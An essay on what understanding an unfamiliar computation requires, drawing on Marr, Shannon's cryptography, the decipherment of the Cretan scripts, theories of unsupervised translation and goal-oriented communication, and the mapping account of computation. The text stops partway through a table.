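# Understanding an unfamiliar computation: shared goals or a mapping to our concepts

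## The question, and what it can mean to understand a computation

A computation is a process that turns inputs into outputs by applying definite rules to states. A state is the condition the process is in at a given moment, such as the digits in a calculator's memory or the positions of the gears in a mechanical one. Most computations people encounter come with an explanation, because someone designed them for a use. But a codebreaker has a message and no key, an engineer inherits a program whose author has left, and researchers who train a neural network end up with a system whose inner workings nobody wrote. In these cases the interpreter, meaning the person or system trying to understand the computation, has to work from the computation itself. Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists disagree about what this requires, including whether the interpreter needs some understanding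 of the system's goals or only a way to translate its workings into familiar concepts.

Suppose someone finds a metal box in a storeroom. It has sixteen switches on the front, in two rows of eight, and nine lamps above them. A chip inside runs a single program. The box has no manual or labels. Each setting of the switches always lights the same pattern of lamps. The person may flip switches, open the lid and read the program instruction by instruction. At what point do they understand the computation?

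### Five things the word covers

The interpreter could simply try every setting. There are 2<sup>16</sup> of them, or 65,536, and a patient person could write down the lamps for each. After that they can predict every output, and they may still have no idea what the box does. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, a philosophical paper on whether machines can understand anything, draws the line by compression. Let L(D) be the length in bits of a brute listing of the data, L(H) the length of a hypothesis about them, and L(D | H) the length of whatever the hypothesis leaves unspecified. The hypothesis offers real compression only if

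L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

The notebook holds 65,536 rows of nine lamps, or 589,824 bits. The box adds binary numbers, and the rule for doing so takes only a few lines and accounts for every row. Freeborn treats understanding as a matter of degree, with pure memorisation at the bottom of the scale. The astronomer Tycho Brahe could predict where Mars would be by interpolating between his observations. Johannes Kepler could derive the positions from an ellipse, and Newton could derive the ellipse from a law of force.

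Describing the mechanism is a separate achievement. It means explaining how each state of the box leads to the next, by identifying which instruction runs, what it takes in and what it changes. An interpreter could do this for the whole program without noticing that it performs addition. Similarly, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out that a full map of the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain how its nervous system produces behaviour. The worm is an imperfect example, since a wiring map leaves out much of what the cells do. Even a complete description of a mechanism doesn't always allow quick prediction. Some processes are computationally irreducible, which means that nobody can find the outcome with substantially less work than running them.

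To describe the computation in familiar concepts, the interpreter needs an encoding and a mapping. An encoding is a convention for what physical or symbolic states stand for. In the box, an up switch stands for 1, a down switch for 0, and a row of switches for a binary number. A mapping is a rule that assigns the interpreter's concepts to the system's states, such as "thirty-seven" to one pattern of switches. When the upper row is set to 37 (00100101) and the lower row to 5 (00000101), the lamps show 000101010, which is 42.

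How we describe a computation depends on the encoding we choose. Suppose the interpreter reverses the encoding, so that "up" and "lit" stand for 0. The upper row now counts as *x* = 255 − *a* instead of *a*, the lower row counts as *y* = 255 − *b* instead of *b*, and the lamps show 511 − (*a* + *b*), which equals *x* + *y* + 1. Both accounts fit all 65,536 input combinations, but the first describes the box as an adder, while the second describes it as an adder with an extra 1 that needs explaining. A person can also have the concept without knowing the mechanism. Most shoppers know that the till adds up prices but could not say how.

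Someone who is certain that the box adds may still not know what it is for, since it might have totalled prices, votes or hours worked. A system's purpose is the result its behaviour serves to bring about, and people can lose this kind of knowledge while keeping others. In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr recalls a lecture by Elizabeth Warrington on patients with damage to the brain's parietal lobes. Patients with damage on the left often could not name an object or state its purpose, but could convey that they had grasped its shape, even from an odd angle. Patients with damage on the right knew the use, weight and material of a pail if they saw it from the side, but vehemently denied that it could be a pail when they saw it from above. These findings concern seeing objects and apply to programs only by analogy, but they suggest that knowing what something is like is separate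 from knowing what it is for.

Finally, an interpreter may be able to change the system and foresee what will follow. An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal state, made to see what else changes. Good predictions do not guarantee good interventions. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable* describes a model trained on hospital records, which found that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of severe complications. The pattern was real, but it existed because the hospital's policy was to send these patients to intensive care, and the care worked. Treating them less urgently because of their low risk would have removed the cause of that low risk. People also commonly control systems without knowing how they work, as when a tenant uses a thermostat to warm a room by two degrees without knowing anything about the wiring.

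### Marr's three levels

Marr's is the best-known scheme for distinguishing these kinds of understanding. In the closing dialogue of *Vision*, Marr compares a mathematical formula, a piece of retina and a silicon chip, and holds that all three do the same thing at the most general level of description. He claims that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he explains using a supermarket cash register.

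The top level concerns what the device computes and why. The register computes addition. Marr derives the "why" from rules that shoppers take for granted: buying nothing costs nothing, neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles affects the total, and returning an item cancels its price. He calls it a theorem that these rules define addition, but that is too strong, because another operation also satisfies all four. It compares two prices in binary, column by column, and puts a 1 wherever the digits differ, so two identical tins of soup would cost nothing. For whole cents, addition becomes the only possibility if we add the rule that a one-cent item raises any bill by exactly one cent. The mistake doesn't undermine Marr's general point, but it shows how easily a stated purpose can leave open which computation would serve it.

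The middle level covers the representation and the algorithm. For Marr, a representation is a formal system for making certain information explicit, plus a specification of how the system does this. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two, and binary does the reverse. The algorithm is the procedure that works on the representation, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the physical realisation. Marr mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, that plays perfect tic-tac-toe.

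Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, described four levels instead of three, with a separate one for mechanisms such as adders and memories. In both versions the levels constrain one another only loosely, and Marr thought the top one was the most important and the most neglected. Studying perception through neurons alone, he wrote, was like studying bird flight through feathers alone, because feathers make sense only once one understands aerodynamics. Starting from the top level is sound advice for a cash register, because everybody already knows what shopping is. The person who finds the box in the storeroom does not know its purpose and must guess it from the parts.

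Marr's top level also combines two of the five achievements, stating what the system computes and saying what it is for. He argues for each separately, and the dispute about goals depends on the distinction between them.

### Neural networks, briefly

Neural networks are the unfamiliar computations that come up most often in this debate. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The most common function leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit with weights 2 and −1 and constant 1, given the inputs 3 and 4, computes 2·3 − 4 + 1 = 3 and passes on 3. Given 1 and 5, it computes −2 and passes on 0. The numbers a network computes internally in this way while processing an input are called activations. Freeborn writes a layer as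 σ(*Wx* + *b*), where *x* is the list of incoming numbers, *W* the table of weights, *b* the constants and σ the fixed function. A deep network has many such layers, each feeding the next. A network that classifies small pictures as cat or not-cat might take in 784 numbers, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, and output a probability.

A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights. It compares the network's outputs with the desired ones on a large set of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. Researchers then test the network on examples that weren't used in training, to check that it has learned regularities and not just memorised. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) compares this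 to the difference between a belief a person has even when asleep and a judgment the person is making now. The belief would correspond to something in the weights, and the judgment to something in the activations.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observed that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students understand those lines perfectly well. Anyone can also inspect every number in the trained network, so in one sense the description is complete. But there was no compact account of how the trained network works, and they concluded that, for the time being, people understood networks best through the rules by which they learn. They allowed that compact descriptions might be found, and much later research has looked for them.

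Marr's levels also apply to neural networks, at least as a way to identify what a claim about a network describes. He et al. (2024) use grammar as an example. "The model can complete sentences grammatically" describes the task. "It finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and picks the verb form" describes an algorithm, and "these units encode the number of the subject" describes the realisation. Evidence for a claim at one level is not automatically evidence for a claim at another. He et al. judged that most research had focused on the realisation and rather little on the task.

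### Two positions, and three claims about goals

One position holds that a computation makes sense only through purposes that the interpreter can adopt. Its best argument is about error. Suppose one lamp on the box has burnt out. A mechanical explanation covers the dead lamp as fully as the lit ones, because no current flows through it and so it gives no light. But that explanation doesn't make the dead lamp a fault, just as it doesn't make the lamps the output and the chip's heat a by-product. "Fault", "output" and "noise" apply only once somebody has settled what the box ought to do, so on this view there must be a purpose before there is any computation to explain.

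Marr supplies a biological case that fits the argument well. Werner Reichardt and Tomaso Poggio worked out the visual signal that steers a housefly left or right:

*R* = *D*(ψ) − *r*(ψ)·ψ̇,

where ψ is the direction of a target in the fly's visual field and ψ̇ the speed at which that direction changes. The term *D* keeps the target centred, and *r* is roughly constant. The formula describes the signal without any mention of a goal. But its built-in values suit the interception of another fly a few inches away, and they fail for an elephant at a hundred yards, which the fly will sometimes chase as well. To call the second chase a mistake, or to say why the values are what they are, one has to know what the chasing is for.

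The opposing position holds that a faithful translation into the interpreter's concepts is enough. Suppose a mapping takes every state of the system to a state in the interpreter's description, each step of the system matches a step of the description, and the match survives when the interpreter changes something in the system. The interpreter can then predict the system, explain how it works and alter it with foreseen results. If the system has a purpose, that purpose is one more fact to translate. In the case of the burnt-out lamp, "the owner wanted this to light" is a statement about the owner, which anyone can make without wanting the lamp to light. If the system has no purpose, the translation leaves nothing out. Astronomers understand the orbits of planets, which serve no purpose. Freeborn's requirements do not include goals. They are an internal model that tracks the target without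 memorising it, principles that connect the terms of the model to those of the target, and the ability to derive predictions.

Put this way the two sides look further apart than they are, because the first position runs together three claims of very different strength.

The strongest claim is that an interpreter must share a system's goal to understand it. As a general requirement this looks weak, because Reichardt and Poggio explained how flies intercept other flies in mid-air, presumably without sharing that goal. Its defenders might limit the claim to cases like rituals or jokes, where someone who doesn't feel the point may misjudge what should come next. They would then need to show that an opaque program is more like these cases than like the fly.

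A more modest claim is that the interpreter must know what the system's goal is but need not share it. Chalmers gives the strongest reason to believe this about AI systems. An interpreter might establish that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a network, but that finding fits "kill humans" and "don't kill humans" equally well. Even identifying a whole proposition is not enough, since a system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or may be trying to cause one. Chalmers uses "goal" broadly enough that a thermostat can have one, so his argument doesn't depend on whether machines have minds. The claim does not apply to systems without goals, such as the planets. Where it does apply, a defender of translation can accept it, because a translation that leaves out a goal the system really has is incomplete. It is harder to say whether anyone can identify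 such goals by examining a mechanism, and more of the disagreement depends on that question than one would think from either side's slogans.

The third claim is that the interpreter must have goals of their own, which select what to explain. Marr's numerals already suggest this, since every representation makes some information explicit and pushes the rest into the background, and somebody has to choose which. Stephen Wolfram, in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, extends the thought to science as a whole, which in his view mostly produces accounts that fit what people already understand and discuss. The claim requires nothing of the system, so it applies even to a thunderstorm. Those who see understanding as translation into the interpreter's concepts can accept it with little change to their view, which already refers to the interpreter. They would object only to the further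 claim that the choice makes the answer arbitrary. Someone who cares only about the ninth lamp on the box will ignore most of what the box does, but will still be right or wrong in saying that this lamp lights exactly when the sum reaches 256.

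## Decoding a message in an unknown code

Someone who picks up an encrypted radio message has to recover the encoding from the text alone. They can't ask the sender for another message, or experiment as the person who found the metal box could by flipping a switch and watching the lamps. There is a fairly exact theory of how much text it takes to recover an encoding, so codebreaking is a good place to start testing the claims about goals.

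### How many letters fix a key

The theory comes from *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) by the American mathematician Claude Shannon. It treats a cipher as a set of keys, each of which turns messages into cryptograms in its own reversible way. The interpreter knows which kind of cipher the sender uses but not which key. If the kind of cipher is also unknown, the interpreter can treat it as part of the key. The interpreter also has some idea of how likely each message is before seeing the cryptogram. Seeing it changes these probabilities, and the interpreter has broken the cryptogram when a single message has nearly all of the probability.

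Suppose the sender moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, and the cryptogram is IURJ. Moving each letter back three places gives FROG, and moving each back six gives COLD. No other shift produces an English word, so an interpreter can't tell from these four letters alone which message was sent. An interpreter who knows that the sender runs a weather station will prefer COLD. With a few more letters, the interpreter could identify the right shift without that knowledge, because a wrong shift may produce one English word by accident but hardly ever produces a whole sentence.

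The length at which such accidents run out is the unicity distance:

*N* = *H*(*K*) / *D*.

*H*(*K*) is the entropy of the key, which for equally likely keys is the logarithm of their number. *D* is the redundancy of the language, the difference between the information a letter could carry and the information it does carry. In a simple substitution cipher, where each letter of the alphabet always stands for the same other letter, there are 26! keys, or about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so *H*(*K*) is log<sub>2</sub>(26!), or about 88.4 bits. One letter out of 26 could carry 4.7 bits, but in English text it carries about 1.5 because much of the text is predictable, such as the *u* after a *q*. The redundancy is therefore about 3.2 bits a letter, and *H*(*K*) / *D* is 88.4 / 3.2, or about 28 letters.

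The formula comes from counting the wrong keys that would produce English by chance. A fraction of roughly 2<sup>−3.2*N*</sup> of all *N*-letter strings reads as English, so if someone tries all 2<sup>88.4</sup> keys on a cryptogram of *N* letters, about 2<sup>88.4 − 3.2*N*</sup> of them will yield English by chance. For 10 letters, that is around 10<sup>17</sup> keys, though many of these differ only in letters that the cryptogram doesn't contain. For 40 letters, the chance that even one wrong key yields English is about one in a trillion.

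The figure of 28 is only approximate. Shannon put the redundancy of English lower, at about 2.3 bits a letter, and dividing by that value gives 38. His summary gives 30, but only because it takes the base-ten logarithm of 26! to be about 20, when it is nearly 27. Later in the paper he makes a more careful calculation, which allows for the fact that a short message doesn't use the whole alphabet and so doesn't use the whole key. This gives about 27 letters, and experiments agreed with it. With 30 letters there was nearly always only one solution, and with 20 it was usually easy to find several. Because some letters of the alphabet may not appear, 28 letters determine the message but not quite the whole key. For example, a message with no *z* doesn't show how the sender would have written one.

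Even with enough text, trying every substitution key would take too long. A machine that tested a billion keys a second would need about 13 billion years. People who solve these puzzles in newspapers instead begin with the most common letters and the shortest words, and each correct guess makes the next one easier.

Shannon also used the unicity distance to judge claimed solutions. A solution is trustworthy if its key makes sense of much more text than the unicity distance, but highly suspicious, however clever, if the text is about that long or shorter. Enthusiasts have found many hidden messages in Shakespeare's plays that name Francis Bacon as the author, usually by methods so flexible that they could have found almost anything.

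The interpreter can do all this without sharing the sender's goals. Cryptographers conventionally call anyone who may intercept a message "the enemy", and the enemy often wants the opposite of what the sender wants. A captain who decodes an order to sink his own ship still understands it. But the interpreter does need to know which messages are likely. Knowing the sender's goals can help with that, as it did with COLD, and Shannon notes that words expected in a particular cryptogram can expose even a well-designed cipher. The interpreter uses the goal only as evidence about the words, and with an ordinary cipher, knowing the goal is unnecessary if the text is long enough.

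According to Shannon, only extreme errors in the interpreter's estimates matter much in practice, because the number of possible messages grows exponentially with length while the measures of information are logarithmic. But if the intercepted message passed between Martian invaders, he said, the estimates would probably be too uncertain to mean anything.

### Two scripts from Crete

Archaeologists have faced a milder version of the Martian problem. Linear B is a script of around ninety syllable signs that palace officials in Bronze Age Crete and mainland Greece used to keep accounts on clay tablets. When the English architect Michael Ventris worked on it, nobody knew which language it recorded. The American classicist Alice Kober had already found sets of words that began alike and ended differently, as words do in a language with case endings. Ventris used such patterns to arrange the signs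 in a grid, with a shared consonant in each row and a shared vowel in each column, before he knew what most of the sounds were.

In 1952 Ventris guessed that certain words found only on the Cretan tablets were the names of towns such as Knossos and Amnisos. The guess gave him the sounds of a few signs, he used the grid to work out the sounds of others, and the resulting words were Greek. He had expected a relative of Etruscan, so he had not just read his own theory into the tablets. Once he had identified the language, he could use what scholars knew about Greek to judge what the tablets were likely to contain. A tablet from Pylos that he had not used in the decipherment then provided a test. It shows vessels with four handles, three handles and none, and the words beside the drawings describe them correctly when read with his sound values.

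Linear A is the older script from which Linear B borrowed many of its signs. Scholars can sound out much of it by giving the shared signs their Linear B sound values, assuming the sounds didn't change much. They still can't read it, because the words don't match any known language and the surviving texts are mostly short lists. They have recovered much of the encoding from signs to sounds, but very little of the mapping from words to concepts.

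One of the exceptions is *ku-ro*. It stands near the end of lists, before a number that equals the sum of the numbers above it, so it almost certainly means "total". Arithmetic made this translation possible, as Greek did for Linear B. The modern reader and the Minoan scribe both know how to add, and that was enough to translate the word, even though the reader doesn't share the scribe's interest in whether the palace received its figs.

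### Messages that look like noise

Both the formula and the tablets depend on redundancy, which a sender can remove. Suppose a weather station reports sun, cloud, rain and snow as 00, 01, 10 and 11, and each is equally likely every day, whatever the weather was the day before. The digits then have the same statistics as a series of coin tosses. There are 24 ways to match the four pairs to the four kinds of weather, and all produce equally plausible weather records. In the formula, *D* is zero, so no length of text is enough to identify the correct match.

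The same holds for any perfectly compressed message. If the digit 1 turned up more often than 0, or if one pattern tended to follow another, the sender could use that regularity to shorten the message further. A message that can't be shortened any further therefore has no regularity for an interpreter to find. Shannon calls a cipher "ideal" if it leaves the interpreter with many reasonable solutions however much material they receive, and he proves that almost any simple cipher becomes ideal when all letters are equally likely and independent. Real languages can only approach this. Shannon estimates that deleting the vowels before encrypting would divide the redundancy by three or four, which would raise the unicity distance for simple substitution from 28 letters to around 100.

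A listener at the weather station could break the code within days by comparing the messages with the weather outside the window. The limit applies only when the listener can't observe anything outside the text that varies with it.

People might not recognise a message from elsewhere in the galaxy. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram guesses that extraterrestrials talking among themselves would produce signals with essentially no detectable regularities, because they would compress their data. Only a beacon meant to attract strangers would need to contain regularities. Some of the radio noise that astronomers attribute to simple physical processes could therefore be messages, although he offers no evidence that it is.

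Wolfram also doubts that finding regularities in a signal would do much to show that it was meant as a message. It can be almost impossible to tell whether someone speaking an unfamiliar human language is making sense. Birdsong sounds organised, but at least some of its elaborate parts come directly from the way air flows through the bird's vocal tract. Wolfram rejects prime numbers, a popular choice for a universal greeting, because a vast range of systems with no apparent intelligence can generate them. A large amount of computation isn't a reliable sign of intelligence either, since turbulent gas around a star probably does more of it than people have done in all of history. He allows that a mechanism might suggest a purpose if its rules were the simplest that could produce its output, but someone who receives only the signal doesn't see the mechanism.

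A sender might try to get round this by transmitting the solution to a very hard problem, which would be easy to describe by its purpose but difficult to explain by its mechanism. Wolfram thinks this would fail, because an exhaustive search is always a possible mechanism, and nature does enough computing that effort alone proves nothing. *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (Juba and Sudan, 2007), a paper in theoretical computer science, describes a cleverer version. The sender picks a secret number *x* and a function *f* that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse, then transmits *f* and *f*(*x*), and only afterwards *x* itself with the working. At first the receiver can't compress what has arrived, but once the last part arrives, the whole transmission can be compressed to little more than *f* and *x*. Juba and Sudan regard this pattern as a sign of intelligence. The objection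 about exhaustive search has less force here, since the sender started from the answer and never had to search. But a mindless device could conceivably do the same, so Wolfram's more general doubt about reading a purpose from a signal alone remains.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, is far more optimistic about what can be learned from raw data. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), stars across the galaxy begin to brighten or dim, one each second, by a factor of exactly 256. People on this Earth are on average much cleverer than in our world, and they record the changes as binary digits. The digits are highly redundant. The second group of 32 differs from the first in only seven places, and after 16,384 digits the sequence approximately repeats. When the flickering stops after a month and a half, the digits form a grid of 256 rows, each with 512 groups of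 32 digits.

After years of work, researchers have two main theories. One is that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. To guard against models that only fit the data they were built on, researchers test the theories by showing bright students only the first 32 rows and asking them to predict the other 224. A second grid arrives after ten years. Its first 128 digits fit small movements in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like the next state of any leading automaton. When the aliens try to teach humanity their sign for "rock" millennia later, humans have already worked out much of the physics of the aliens' universe.

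Yudkowsky accepts that there is a theoretical limit on what one can infer from data. On average, one extra binary digit can't remove more than half of the remaining probability. A redundant message can't carry more information than its compressed version, and a digit uncorrelated with some quantity gives no information about it. He argues that this limit lies far beyond anything people achieve. For Shannon's cipher, the limit would allow 89 binary digits to single out one key among 26!, while a real cryptogram takes 28 letters, or about 130 binary digits.

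The story is fiction, and it shows what Yudkowsky finds plausible. It conflicts with Wolfram's view less than it first appears to, because the aliens send something close to an uncompressed film, full of the regularities that Wolfram expects in a beacon and not in ordinary traffic. Had they compressed it perfectly, the people of Earth would have had no repeating rows to start from. The two writers disagree about how far an interpreter can get without prior knowledge of the sender. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner replaces that knowledge with a general preference for simple hypotheses and considers every computable one, which takes infinite computing power. The humans in his story rely on genius and a great deal of time. They understand the physics long before they learn what the aliens want, and when they do learn it, they don't share that goal and spend the rest of the story planning their escape.

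### Translating without a dictionary

Whale calls are a more practical case. Machine translation systems can sometimes learn to translate between two human languages without any translated examples, by finding a simple transformation that makes the statistics of one match those of the other. Researchers have tried something similar between the internal representations of two neural networks. But English and French texts are mostly about the same things, and whales don't communicate about many things that people write about, such as smartphones. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask when translation would still be possible despite such differences.

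They first have to define a correct translation. Their standard is a hypothetical mermaid, fluent in both English and the language of sperm whales, who translates whatever English can express. Where English has no word she may have to fall back on "(something about echolocation)". A translator's error is the share of texts on which it differs from hers. The learner never meets the mermaid. It has *m* recorded texts and a prior ρ, a measure of how plausible a piece of English would be as a translation. A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, could supply the prior. For instance, GPT-3 rates a calf nursing from its mother more than a thousand times likelier than a calf nursing from its father. The learner then searches a family of candidate translators *f* for the one that minimises

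Σ log(1 / ρ(*f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*))),

where *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>m</sub>* are the recorded texts. It picks the translator whose output is the most plausible overall.

The hope is that mistranslations can be detected because they produce improbable text. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a short text in which an animal has just been to the reef, where there were many sea turtles. GPT-3 assigns this text a probability of about 10<sup>−22</sup>. If a bad translator changes the first "reef" to "ocean basin" but not the second, the text becomes less coherent and its probability drops to 10<sup>−26</sup>. If it changes both, the text is coherent again but its probability is still only about 10<sup>−25</sup>, presumably because turtles don't live at the bottom of an ocean basin. A translator that also changed the turtles would produce improbable text somewhere else.

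The approach assumes that the family of translators the learner searches includes the correct one, and that the prior never rules out a correct translation. The main results also assume that different source texts have different translations. The most important assumption is that the family of translators is restricted in some way. Without a restriction, a translator could match the first whale call to the first line of a novel, the second call to the second line, and so on, and its output would be perfectly plausible.

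How much data the learner needs depends on the model of language, and Goldwasser and colleagues analyse two. In one, each sentence expresses a link between two concepts, such as which animal eats which. Their example uses three Welsh sentences and English sentences stating that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks and herring eat small crustaceans. *Bwytaodd* appears in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". *Siarc* appears twice in one sentence, as only "sharks" does in English. *Eog* appears alongside *siarc*, so it should mean "salmon", which leaves *bennog* for "herring". These inferences don't rely on *siarc* sounding like "shark".

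For this model, with at least 99% probability, the error is at most of the order of

log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α) · √(*r* log *n* / *m*).

Here *n* is the number of concepts in the target language, *r* is the number in the source language, and *d* is the average number of links per concept. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how far the two languages agree about which links exist. More recordings reduce the second term but not the first, which doesn't depend on *m*. For example, if two animals eat the same things and are eaten by the same things, no number of sentences about eating can distinguish them. If α halves, keeping the second term the same requires four times as many recordings, and keeping the first the same requires four times as many links per concept. The bound improves as languages become more complex, because each concept has more links that distinguish it from the others.

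The other model assumes no structure at all in the source language. The languages share only an absence, in that a random fraction α of texts, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", occurs in neither. If log |Θ| is the number of bits needed to specify a translator within its family, and |*T*| the number of different texts in the source language, the error is of the order of

log |Θ| / (α · min(*m*, |*T*|)).

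For a translator that takes a million bits to specify, with α at 0.1 and a target error of 5%, the full version of the theorem requires about 830 million recorded texts. The language must also have at least 13 billion possible texts. Fewer recordings may be enough, because the constants in the proof are loose, but Goldwasser and colleagues also show that in some cases no method can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor. Still, the bound depends on *m* in much the same way as it would if someone supplied the correct translation of every recording.

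These results are about information, so, as with the substitution cipher, there might be enough text to determine the answer even if finding it would take far too long. Goldwasser and colleagues, who work with the sperm whale research project Project CETI, tested the theorems on synthetic languages rather than whale recordings. In one experiment, the source language had nine concepts and the target language had ten. The experiments support the mathematics, but they can't show that whale communication is complex enough for it to apply, or that a model trained on human writing assigns sensible probabilities to what whales would discuss. Using this prior means assuming that whales mostly communicate things that would seem reasonable to an English reader who knows about whales, which is close to what philosophers call charity in interpretation.

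It is also hard to know whether a decoding has worked. Millions of fluent translations that stay consistent with one another over time would be a good sign, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

### An interpreter who can reply

Juba and Sudan start from the same difficulty. Suppose an extraterrestrial, Alice, uses the word "left" for right and "clockwise" for anticlockwise, and makes every other switch needed to keep her language consistent. She and a human, Bob, could have a conversation that makes sense to both of them. There is no point in requiring Bob to detect a difference that nothing in the conversation can reveal. Juba and Sudan therefore count the conversation as a success if Bob gets what he wanted from it.

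In their model, Bob wants the answer to a yes-or-no question that is too hard for him, such as whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, played on a very large board. Alice is powerful enough to answer it, but she and Bob share no language. She counts as helpful if some efficient procedure, which Bob may not know, would get correct answers from her regardless of what anyone had said to her before. The last condition excludes an Alice who flips a secret coin before each answer and reverses the answer on heads, because nobody could use the information she would, in a sense, be giving out.

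Bob works through a list of all possible procedures for talking to Alice, giving each one a limited time because some would never finish. When a procedure produces an answer, he checks it by using the procedure as one side of an interactive proof. In such a proof, a weak questioner asks randomised follow-up questions, and replies that support a false claim will almost never be consistent. If the proof fails, Bob has lost only time, and he tries the next procedure. If it succeeds, he can accept the answer with only a tiny chance of error, even if he has misunderstood everything else about Alice.

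Such a Bob can provably succeed with every helpful Alice on any problem in the class PSPACE. This class contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question, however long it takes. Outside PSPACE, Bob can no longer check the answers. If every efficient and reversible translation of a possible Alice's language also belongs to a possible Alice, then each Bob fails with at least one helpful Alice on these problems.

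Bob may also need a very long time. To prove this, Juba and Sudan imagine an Alice who ignores every message that doesn't begin with a certain password. Once Bob knows the password, talking to her is as easy as talking to any other Alice. Until then, each wrong attempt gets the same empty reply, which tells him only that the attempt was wrong. A 20-bit password has 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possibilities, so at one attempt a second Bob might need 12 days. For 40 bits he might need 35,000 years. If Bob could manage in much less time, he would have to stop before trying every password, so with some helpful Alice he would reach his verdict without hearing anything useful. Since the verdict still has to be right, he could have solved the problem without her. The lower bound therefore assumes that fast randomised algorithms can't solve everything in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe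 but nobody has proved.

This obstacle differs from the one Shannon measured. A substitution cipher has 26! keys, far more than 2<sup>20</sup>, but people can solve one quickly because a partly correct key yields partly readable text. Someone guessing a password gets no such feedback. The time needed to learn a language depends on whether partly correct guesses give feedback, as well as on the number of possible languages. Juba and Sudan accept that their model allows for stranger languages than anyone is likely to meet, and suggest that restricting the class of languages might permit faster learning.

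People rarely talk in order to solve hard problems, and two later papers extend the idea to other goals. In *Universal Semantic Communication II*, Juba and Sudan (2008) distinguish the effect Bob wants in the world from what he can observe of it. They show that, under some technical conditions, Bob can achieve a goal with every helpful partner exactly when there is a suitable related goal whose achievement he can verify. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011) give the most general version in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*. Their model has a user, a server, and an imaginary referee who watches the state of the world and decides whether the user has reached the goal.

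Their standard example is a computer that needs to print a page on a printer whose format it doesn't know. The computer tries one format after another and keeps the first that works. To tell whether a format works, it needs what Goldreich and colleagues call sensing, a test it can run itself in place of the referee's verdict. The test must eventually give a negative result if the computer is not making progress, and it must keep giving a positive result for at least one strategy that succeeds. A computer that checks only whether the printer makes a noise may settle on a format that prints gibberish. Given an adequate test, the theorem guarantees a single universal strategy that achieves the goal with any server in the class, as long as some strategy would have worked with that server.

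The number of spoiled pages depends on the order of the list. If the right format is fortieth, the user may spoil 39 pages first, so using prior knowledge to put the most likely formats at the top can save paper. Goldreich and colleagues prove that for a natural class of servers no universal strategy can do much better than searching through such a list, though they conjecture that other natural classes allow a much faster search. They present the system to show what is possible and don't recommend building it. For goals that consist of a single finite session, they also prove that sensing is necessary as well as sufficient.

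In all these proofs, the goal belongs to the user. Without one, the user would have nothing to test and no reason to keep one protocol over another. The server doesn't need a goal, and if it has one, the user doesn't need to know it. A printer is helpful simply because some sequence of messages would make it print the page. Where both parties have goals, Juba and Sudan ask only that the goals be verifiable and compatible, which is a much weaker condition than sharing them. For example, a shopkeeper who wants money and a tourist who wants soup have different goals but can reach an understanding by pointing.

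But a user may achieve a goal without understanding much. The computer that finds a working format can print, but it may have no other information about the printer. Goldreich and colleagues associate the meaning of communication with the goal it achieves, and compare their model to Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a builder who calls out "slab!" and an assistant who brings one. Juba and Sudan were more careful in their first paper, where they wrote that we should not conclude from Bob's success that he has learned Alice's language.

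How much of the language Bob has to get right depends on what he is trying to do. If he only wants a conversation that seems natural, he will never discover that Alice has left and right the wrong way round, but he will find out the first time he asks her to put a crate against the left-hand wall of a room he can see.

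## Mapping a system's states to concepts, and when the mapping is empty

Bob can check his translation by giving Alice instructions, but someone who proposes a mapping for a chip or a brain may have nobody to instruct. The obvious test, which is much too easy to pass, is to look up what the new state stands for each time the system changes and check that the computation's rules lead there.

### A rock that finds common divisors

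Philosophers call the idea behind the test the simple mapping account. It holds that a physical system performs a computation if there is a mapping *f* from the system's physical states to the computation's states such that, whenever the system passes from state *p* to state *q*, the computation's rules lead from *f*(*p*) to *f*(*q*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that the mathematical theory of computation doesn't cover how abstract computations relate to physical ones, so some account of that relation is necessary.

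Take Euclid's algorithm, which finds the largest number that divides two others. It replaces a pair (*a*, *b*) with *b* and the remainder of *a* divided by *b*, and repeats this until the remainder is zero. From 48 and 18 it goes to 18 and 12, then to 12 and 6, then to 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. Now suppose a rock lies in the sun from noon until 12:03. Its exact physical state, down to the last molecule, is different each minute. If we call the four states *r*<sub>0</sub> to *r*<sub>3</sub>, an interpreter can write this table:

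| Time | Rock's state | Euclid on 48 and 18 | Euclid on 35 and 21 | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | *r*<sub>0</sub> | 48, 18 | 35, 21 | A |
| 12:01 | *r*<sub>1</sub> | 18, 12 | 21, 14 | B |
| 12:02 | *r*<sub>2</sub> | 12, 6 | 14, 7 | A |
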